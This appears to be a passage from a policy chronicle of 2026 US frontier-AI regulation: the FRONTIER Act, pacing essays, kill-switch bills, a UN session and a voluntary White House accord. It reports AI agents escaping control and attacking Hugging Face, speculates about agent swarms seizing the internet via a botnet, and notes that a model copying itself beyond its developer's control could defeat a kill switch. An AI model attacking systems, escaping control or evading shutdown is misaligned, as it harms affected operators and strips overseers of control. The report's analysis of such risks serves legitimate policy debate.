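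He also found gaps in the draft. It protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, although the most dangerous work at an AI company might be legal. It also left unclear whether a developer had to do anything when an auditor found its safeguards inadequate.

In exchange, the draft would have suspended for three years all state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. According to a document from Trahan's office, the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. But the document also listed a California law on disclosing training data among those that would be suspended, so the clause was not limited to laws on catastrophic risk. Bullock would have accepted replacing state frontier laws with a federal one, but he expected courts to read the clause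 more broadly and judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

Others objected for reasons that were hard to reconcile:

- Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum.
- The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union gave the draft a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).
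- NetChoice, the technology trade group, said that the "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets.
- Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that the government had enough staff to enforce the rules.
- Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the House Democrats' commission on AI also found the draft inadequate. Weaker audits might have gained NetChoice's support but would have lost the support of the safety groups. Dropping preemption would have removed the industry's main reason to accept a federal law.

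### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

The sponsors responded by cutting the draft down. On July 23 the same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which turned the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the one Congress was debating in September. They introduced it the same week as OpenAI's Hugging Face disclosure, and Houchin cited the escape in support of the bill.

| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
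|---|---|---|
| Scope | Frontier safety, education, jobs, research and cybersecurity | Frontier safety |
| Who has the main duties | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending |
| Outside checks | Audits by licensed organizations | Annual compliance audits; continuous assessment of the very largest developers |
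| Power to stop a model | No clear remedy if safeguards are inadequate | Emergency orders by the Commerce Secretary |
| State laws blocked | Those specifically regulating AI development, for three years | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports |

Trahan's office explains in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) that the bill counts a developer's AI spending over three years. A start-up that had earned $100 million but spent $2 billion on AI would have the main duties, although it would be too small for California's equivalent rules. The continuous assessments would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. They would examine whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a standard that no state law sets. The summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident even if no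 one is hurt, so the July escape would probably have counted.

The emergency orders are the bill's strongest provision. An assessor who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to alert the Commerce Secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order would last up to 90 days and could be renewed only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the courts. Penalties for violations would reach up to $10 million a day. The bill would bar federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, apparently to prevent a repeat of June's export order.

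This power falls short of what Amodei had requested. In aviation, a manufacturer has to show that a new design is safe before it carries passengers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could release a model without passing an official test, and the government could stop it only after finding an imminent danger.

The narrower bill was better received. A policy manager at Secure AI Now credited the sponsors with using "extensive feedback", in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. On September 15 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company supported parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for outside assessments. Altman had recommended independent audits to the Senate in 2023, but there had been no such bill for the company to support.

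House leaders had not given the bill a vote, and it was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee in early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). On September 16, Trahan, Obernolte and eight other members urged the leadership to act on AI legislation "before true catastrophes occur" (according to Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). The next day, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

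## September 2026: insiders and company heads call for a slower pace

In June, Amodei had asked for government power to keep individual dangerous models off the market, but by September he was worried about the speed of the whole industry. Between September 8 and 23, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. In the same period, the heads of the leading American developers endorsed *pacing*, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, and two of them took their case to the United Nations Security Council.

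### The employees' letter

The call for pacing began with employees. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter from 1,171 people at frontier AI companies, preceded the September warnings. The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, and Amodei. Meta had been absent from the 2023 extinction statement.

The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but it might outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Industry and governments might therefore need "the option to buy time". But each company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The letter asked the US government to support an international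 effort to develop those tools.

This request was smaller than the one in the 2023 pause letter, because nobody would have to slow down yet. A government could meet it by funding research and opening talks. Some signers went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that nobody was willing to leave on their own. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

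### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction*. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity to leave.

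Coxon accused both of his former employers of racing toward self-improving AI without enough caution. He wanted them to coordinate and argued that decisions about safety should not stay inside the companies, according to Kanchwala's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*. He also urged people in the field not to "underestimate" self-improving superintelligence (Bloomberg, *'AI could kill us all'*, 2026).

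Several of his former colleagues agreed publicly while keeping their jobs. Evan Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that this could happen in the next few years.

Coxon gave up money to speak, so his post is hard to dismiss as promotion for the company. But he was reporting his colleagues' beliefs and presented no new experiment or probability. The replies from Hubinger and Marks support his account of opinion inside Anthropic. The July letter is weaker support because its joint statement warns of systems that people cannot control but does not mention extinction.

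### Amodei's essay

On September 12, Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months.

The first was recursive self-improvement. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was becoming better at building its successors. Left unchecked, this could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems. METR's November estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic later gave his claim some independent support.

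The second was the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which he thought every frontier developer should treat as a warning about its own systems. He argued that a swarm of agents with similar faults but greater abilities could have done catastrophic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers under common control. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would grow if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

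Amodei presented this estimate as a worry and did not derive it from a measurement, which he had tried to do for biological weapons in 2023. It depends on both the agents becoming much more capable and developers failing to correct the agents' behavior. The period he named runs from March to September 2027.

By pacing, Amodei did not mean that companies should stop training models. He meant that they should take enough time to make models safe, and that outsiders should confirm they had done so. His plan had three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

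1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to this at once and asked governments to make other companies do the same.
2. *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
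3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The other steps depend on the first, because no company can trust a rival's promise to slow down unless someone can check it. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

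The second step may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products. Antitrust law exists to stop companies from colluding against their customers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted the US government to grant an antitrust waiver.

Amodei's third step was a series of agreements, each harder to reach than the last. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would have the United States and its adversaries test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei compared it to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. He argued that a country would give up little strategic advantage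 by slowing from an extremely fast pace to a somewhat fast one, and that doing so could make AI much safer.

Amodei also wrote that he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could not have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception, so studying them for alignment risks would, in his view, have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and wrote that a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if it gained even a year or two for alignment research.

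That addresses only part of the pause letter's argument, because a legislature could have started work on regulators, audits and liability rules in 2023, with the models that existed then.

Amodei pointed out the plan's main weakness himself. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. If the American lead is shorter than the year or two he hoped for, agreement among democracies will not gain enough time, and the plan will still depend on China.

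### What the other company heads endorsed

Three rivals responded within nine hours, according to the timeline by Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

Elon Musk responded first, quoting the essay on X at about 11 a.m. and adding, "Dario is right." Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter, but Berkowitz called his post a shock, saying incorrectly that he had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. The post did not commit Musk's company, by then called SpaceXAI, to outside evaluators or anything else.

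Sam Altman went furthest. He wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," called the embedded evaluators a "great idea," and promised that OpenAI would have them too. In an interview released the same day, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

Demis Hassabis, who by then chaired Google DeepMind and was chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, responded at 7 p.m. He wrote that the essay "points towards the right path forward" and that "the details need working through". He did not promise to take any of the three steps.

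In the following days, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping, and that AI could go very badly if people lost control of powerful systems or if a few entities ended up with most of the power (Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*). He supported safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He would welcome a "federal framework" of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

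Altman and Amodei emphasized different things on that last point. Both had promised to invite evaluators in, which a company can do without anyone's permission. But Amodei thought some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. Altman's statement was therefore also useful to politicians who did not want to legislate.

By the end of the weekend, two companies had promised to admit evaluators, and all four leaders had agreed that AI should advance more slowly. They had not agreed on how much to slow down, who would measure the slowdown, or what would happen to a company that broke its promise. In Amodei's outline, the evaluators would verify, report and assess, but he did not give them the power to stop a training run.

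David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favored the companies asking for them. His challenge is a reasonable test of the promises, but it doesn't address the problem raised in the employees' letter, which is that a company slowing down alone may lose its place to a rival.

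### Trump and Johnson reject new rules

President Trump responded on Truth Social on Monday, September 14. He wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was "a HOAX", and he likened it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He predicted that data centers and AI would be the greatest engine of economic growth in history and said nobody would stop them during his term. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026)). He insisted that he was not downplaying the risk (ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026)).

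In one of his two arguments, Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He evidently found the request suspicious. Rahm Emanuel, who was President Barack Obama's chief of staff, told a reporter that in his whole career he had never known an industry or a chief executive to ask for regulation (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*), but he drew the opposite conclusion. The rarity of such requests does not show whether this one is sincere.

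Trump also argued that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. June's export order against Claude Fable 5 supports that claim, but it set no safety standard for companies to meet in advance.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, made a calmer case for the same policy. He told CNN on September 13 that Congress should "not smother American innovation". At a press conference two days later, he said that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said, and they could slow down if they wanted to. But he said Congress could not impose a moratorium, because the country would "lose our edge to China".

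Johnson's argument fits what Altman had said about not waiting for Congress, but it does not address the employees' explanation, in their letter, of why a company might want to slow down but not dare to. Only one of the main proposals before Congress called for a moratorium. Most of the others would have required companies to publish safety plans, accept tests or be able to shut a model down.

Johnson also said that he and Trump "are summoning" AI leaders to the White House. On September 29 the administration and the companies announced a voluntary accord.

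### Alarm and doubt in Congress

Many members of Congress were far more worried than their leaders. In the three days after Coxon's post, dozens of them, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Johnny Olszewski, a Maryland Democrat, said Congress should "act with urgency". Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI. Ted Lieu had been privately suggesting such a committee to House Democratic leaders, who had not decided whether to create one if they won the majority in November.

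The doubters came from both parties. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who asked Solender for anonymity, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a select committee because its members could learn the subject and spare everyone else's staff the work. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, accepted that AI had risks but wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for prudence. Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina disagreed with Trump's use of the word "hoax", but he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, some of which Congress could then write into law.

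Other senators doubted that Congress would act more than they doubted the danger. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed election security and the budget among the things the Senate had failed to finish, then asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," according to ABC News.

House Democrats met in private on September 15 to discuss AI. The same day, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon were both on the program of the Pro-Human AI Assembly, a conference in Washington. Sanders also invited his fellow senators to a September 16 briefing by experts. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, had opened an investigation of OpenAI the week before. But several Republican senators told Roll Call that their party's weekly policy lunch on September 15 had not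 covered AI regulation in any depth.

Two letters asked congressional leaders for votes. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for their own bill, writing that recent attacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the danger. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote, according to Solender (2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

The other letter, dated September 16, came from seven Democrats and three Republicans in the House, led by Lori Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and wanted laws to prevent worse ones, especially any that threatened critical infrastructure or the financial system. They said House committees had approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills and that others were ready for committees to consider, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. They asked the leaders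 to move these bills forward but did not insist on a particular one. That made the letter easier for members with rival bills to sign, and Lieu and Jay Obernolte both did.

The House planned to meet for only four more days before the November election, and Johnson intended to use some of that time for a narrow bill on data centers. He signaled that the House would not act on AI safety before its six-week recess, and the recess began without a vote. Many Democrats were already describing AI as a task for 2027, when they hoped to control one or both chambers.

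### The competing bills

Members who wanted to act could not agree on a bill. The table shows the main proposals as of mid-September.

| Sponsors | Main duty | Preemption of state law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte (Republican) and Trahan (Democrat), House | Publish safety frameworks, undergo outside audits and report incidents; Commerce Department could suspend a model in an emergency | Blocks new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Introduced in July 2026; in committee |
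| Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Take part in an Energy Department program that tests advanced models for risks such as loss of control | None reported | Introduced in September 2025; sponsors asking for a vote |
| Lieu (Democrat) and Moran (Republican), House | Build a "kill switch" into powerful frontier models; Homeland Security Department could order a shutdown | None reported | Introduced; no vote scheduled |
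| Kennedy (Republican), Senate | Build in a kill switch that the company controls | None reported | Sponsor planned to seek unanimous consent on September 16 |
| Thune (Republican) and Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Not public; builds on the accountability bill that a Senate committee approved in 2024 | Not public | Still in negotiation |
| Sanders (independent) and Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | None reported | Announced; sponsors promised to introduce it soon |

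Preemption still divided supporters of regulation. It had made Obernolte and Trahan's bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats, according to Roll Call. Trahan told the Pro-Human AI Assembly that the bill should "just be the start", and she revised it later in the autumn.

The sponsors also chose different regulators. Trahan wanted the Commerce Department to do the work "out in the open where the public can see it", rather than hidden inside the national security agencies. Hawley preferred the Energy Department. He thought the administration was right to test models informally but wanted "a little more process around it". Lieu and Moran would have given new powers to the Department of Homeland Security.

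The two kill switch bills differ in who could use the switch. Under John Kennedy's bill only the company could, so the switch would help only if the company recognized an emergency and wanted to end it. Lieu and Moran's bill would also let the government order a shutdown, which would cover cases where the company refused to act. Neither switch would be much use once a model had copied itself to computers outside its developer's control, which could happen in the botnet scenario that worried Amodei.

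Kennedy chose unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual debate or a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks it. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, that he did not know whether anyone would object. He thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election, and probably in the weeks after it.

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, had the most power to bring an AI bill to a vote. He called the bill he was writing with Amy Klobuchar the "right approach" but was unsure whether it would get "any traction". John Barrasso, his deputy, did not expect a vote on any AI bill. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was working on the same text and wondered whether the two parties could agree on it. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the talks. She wanted strong federal standards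 with independent testing and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

The companies disagreed about the Senate talks. According to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), OpenAI was the most supportive company, while Anthropic was skeptical. Democrats and safety groups were also skeptical because they thought the result might let the industry police itself. Two days after Amodei and Altman agreed on the need for pacing, their companies still wanted different things from the committee most likely to write the law.

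The bills also did not closely match the essay's proposals. Only Sanders and Casar's bill would have slowed all frontier AI development, and it went well beyond what Amodei proposed, since he did not want companies to stop training models. The audits and continuous assessments in the Obernolte and Trahan bill came closest to his embedded evaluators. None of the bills' published descriptions mentions the antitrust waiver that the second step of his plan required.

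### The appeal to the United Nations

On September 23, Amodei and Altman spoke at a UN Security Council meeting that France had convened in New York. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman told the members. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Both wanted governments to set safeguards and make sure no single company or country controlled the technology (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

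Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarizes their specific requests, which had much in common. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems for checking what frontier models can do and whether countries keep their commitments, and common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Countries would notify one another of incidents that mattered to global security. These proposals correspond to the easier agreements in his essay. Xinhua's list does not include the "speed limit" on self-improvement.

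Altman asked for common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing information about vulnerabilities. He also said that companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. If developers judge that evidence themselves, the rule would not be much stricter than California's SB 53, which requires them to write their own frameworks, but if a regulator judges it, the rule would amount to the licensing that Altman rejected in 2025.

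Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, openly asked for licensing (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He also called for a common definition of an AI incident. Without one, countries could report the same event differently or not at all.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew other lessons from the attack on his company. He wanted developers to share full *agent traces*, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did, so that others could learn to defend themselves. He saw the biggest danger as an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He recommended wider use of open-source tools. He also warned that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were a person could frighten the public, and said they should not drive decisions.

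Governments quickly disagreed. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads were right to tell the world that "it cannot be left to them" to prevent disaster. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". Trump had said much the same the day before. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, did not support a coalition of democracies either, warning against an "us-vs.-them clique" and urging countries to promote open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

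The Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. A smaller agreement between the two governments seemed more achievable. Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington as the Council met, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that American and Chinese officials had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Amodei had requested something similar.

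## October to December 2026: a voluntary accord, an election and stronger bills

In mid-September, Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies could regulate themselves. Two weeks later, on September 29, President Trump and six of the companies signed an agreement on how they would do so. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in the November 3 election. By early December, one senator had introduced a bill to license frontier models, and three House members had published a draft that would let a federal agency limit how quickly the models improve.

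### The accord of September 29

The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, or SI accord. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general, though researchers use "superintelligence" more narrowly. Trump issued an executive order the same day to rebrand AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The rebranding places no duty on developers, and their promises in the accord are voluntary.

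SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. Nvidia is best known for the chips other companies use to train their models, and SpaceX includes Elon Musk's AI business. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice a year earlier. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined President Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, were not among the six.

Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that each company promised to adopt technical safety controls, set up a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying. These promises are mostly about who checks the company's work, whereas the 2023 commitments were mostly about what to test for, such as help with biological weapons. None of the four promises makes a model's release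 depend on what the auditor finds.

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) used a phrase that has no legal force, but also reported that the signers left open the possibility of writing the accord into law later. The vice president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

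### Whether a release needs approval

No federal law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model, and Trump's June order barred agencies from imposing licensing or preclearance requirements (Defense One, 2026). Yet in December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that a bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalize what the administration was already doing.

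In June the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Claude Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, and by September OpenAI was letting the government review a model before the public saw it. A company that skips the voluntary review now has to consider whether officials will force its own product off the market. It could still take that risk, and the review set up in June covers only hacking.

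An informal veto is a poor substitute for the licensing agency that Sam Altman recommended in 2023. An agency would have to publish its standards, so a company could prepare for them and challenge a refusal. Now a developer has to guess what officials will object to, and the public can't tell whether those officials have considered any risk besides hacking.

### The SI Force sets dates

The task force the government calls the SI Force, which oversees the accord, adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force.

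The accord had given no dates for its commitments. On December 3 the SI Force met the companies and agreed on some, which the White House published that evening on X. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
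| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, who would check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The close deadlines make the promises easier to check. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask a company to name its auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The standards due in January are the companies' own, and the board committee only has to *aim* to meet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, notes that the accord is still nonbinding.

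Even so, the auditors would go beyond what state law requires. California removed compulsory audits from SB 53 before passing it, and New York's RAISE Act doesn't require them. The promise could also become enforceable indirectly. If a company wrote its new auditor into the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, then ended the arrangement without changing the framework, California might have a case against it. A company could avoid this risk by leaving the auditor out of its framework.

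### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 7, while the SI Force was getting organized, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published principles for an AI law that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

Nine days later Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers a confidential draft bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) gives the main terms. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the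 Commerce Department would examine developers and their models, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals that the company had been advocating since June. The draft follows the outline of those proposals, but its power to block releases is narrower than the one Dario Amodei described in his June essay, which would have let the government stop a release when tests showed an unacceptable risk. A risk can be unacceptable without being imminent. For example, a model that could guide an amateur through most of the work of making a pathogen might not threaten anyone until someone decided to use it, so its developer's lawyers could argue that the danger was not imminent.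 The reported list of dangers also leaves out automated AI research, one of the four areas that Amodei wanted tested.

One argument for the narrow wording is that a high threshold would make it harder for officials to force another model's withdrawal for political reasons. They had just made Anthropic withdraw one under powers not written for that purpose, and Amodei had asked in June for protections against arbitrary decisions. Still, a company that warns of catastrophe and also drafts the test for government intervention has a strong interest in where the threshold is set.

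### The midterm elections

Democrats won the House and Senate in November and take control in January 2027. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) relayed the view that voters had signaled they were "unhappy about AI" and that Democrats appeared to be taking this seriously. Democratic leaders had joined the calls for a bill.

The result is weak evidence that voters were worried about catastrophe in particular, because a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections and the public also complains about lost jobs and data centers. A poll published by Hashim and colleagues' newsletter, Transformer, is more relevant because it found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Politicians in both parties have noticed voters' concern. In the same series of articles, Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who had asked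 for prudence in September, urged his party to respond with safeguards that still let the country move fast. Lori Trahan told fellow Democrats that they could not wait until the 2028 election to deliver such safeguards.

Control of Congress will give Democrats the committee chairs and the power to decide which bills get a vote. Johnson in the House and the Republican leadership in the Senate, who stood in the way in September, will lose that power. Democrats will also be able to issue subpoenas, which could force a frontier developer to hand over test results it would prefer to keep private.

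Passing a law is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need Republican support. Trump can also veto bills until his term ends in January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Congress has overridden a veto to enact an AI law once, and it did so because that law, the National AI Initiative Act, was part of a defense bill that members of both parties wanted. The 2022 law on planning for global catastrophic risks also passed in a defense bill. Attaching frontier safety rules to the annual defense bill may again be the most realistic route, though it would give opponents a chance to negotiate weaker rules.

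### Amodei's second essay on pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on November 30, between the election and the new Congress. His September essay had been a plan for companies and governments to coordinate. This one outlines a law, which he thought should include at least five things:

1. *Risk assessments.* Developers would have to assess the dangers of their models.
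2. *Testing and auditing.* They would have to submit to tests and audits.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Developers would have to admit outside evaluators like those Anthropic accepted in September.
4. *A speed limit on self-improvement.* The law would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. *Pacing.* The law would slow the advance of frontier AI more generally.

He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the technology first, its benefits were great, and he believed companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

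Much of Amodei's argument depends on that last belief, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts it instead of arguing for it. Amodei holds that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that a leading company can draw the others toward better practices, partly because job candidates choose employers on that basis. He conceded that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, and doubts that its influence on other companies justifies the faster pace. Both men want binding rules, but their disagreement affects how strict those rules should be and what a regulator should do if a developer cannot show that its next model is safe.

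Amodei's position on state laws differed from the one in his company's reported draft. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. The words "primarily" and "most" leave room for some preemption, so the two documents may be compatible. He also wanted companies to remain liable in court for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation.

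He argued that the United States has other means of holding China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. He supported three bills on export controls. His argument depends on those controls working, and in the same week members of both parties questioned Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, about chips diverted to China through a customer. Huang said he had not known about the diversion, according to Hashim and colleagues.

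### The training delay

Amodei also announced that Anthropic would start following some of these principles without waiting for Congress. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also held back the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and adopted a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.

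Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, before a new model can start work on its successor (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters). Anthropic's own rule requires 14 days. If a company produced a frontier model every four months, Anthropic's wait would take up about an eighth of the cycle, and the legal wait would take up half to three-quarters. Progress would slow by less than these fractions suggest, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

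The gap between the two numbers reflects the problem that frontier employees described in their July letter. A company that waits alone falls behind its rivals, while a law would make all of them wait. The gap also means that Anthropic's example tests only a mild version of what Amodei wants Congress to impose.

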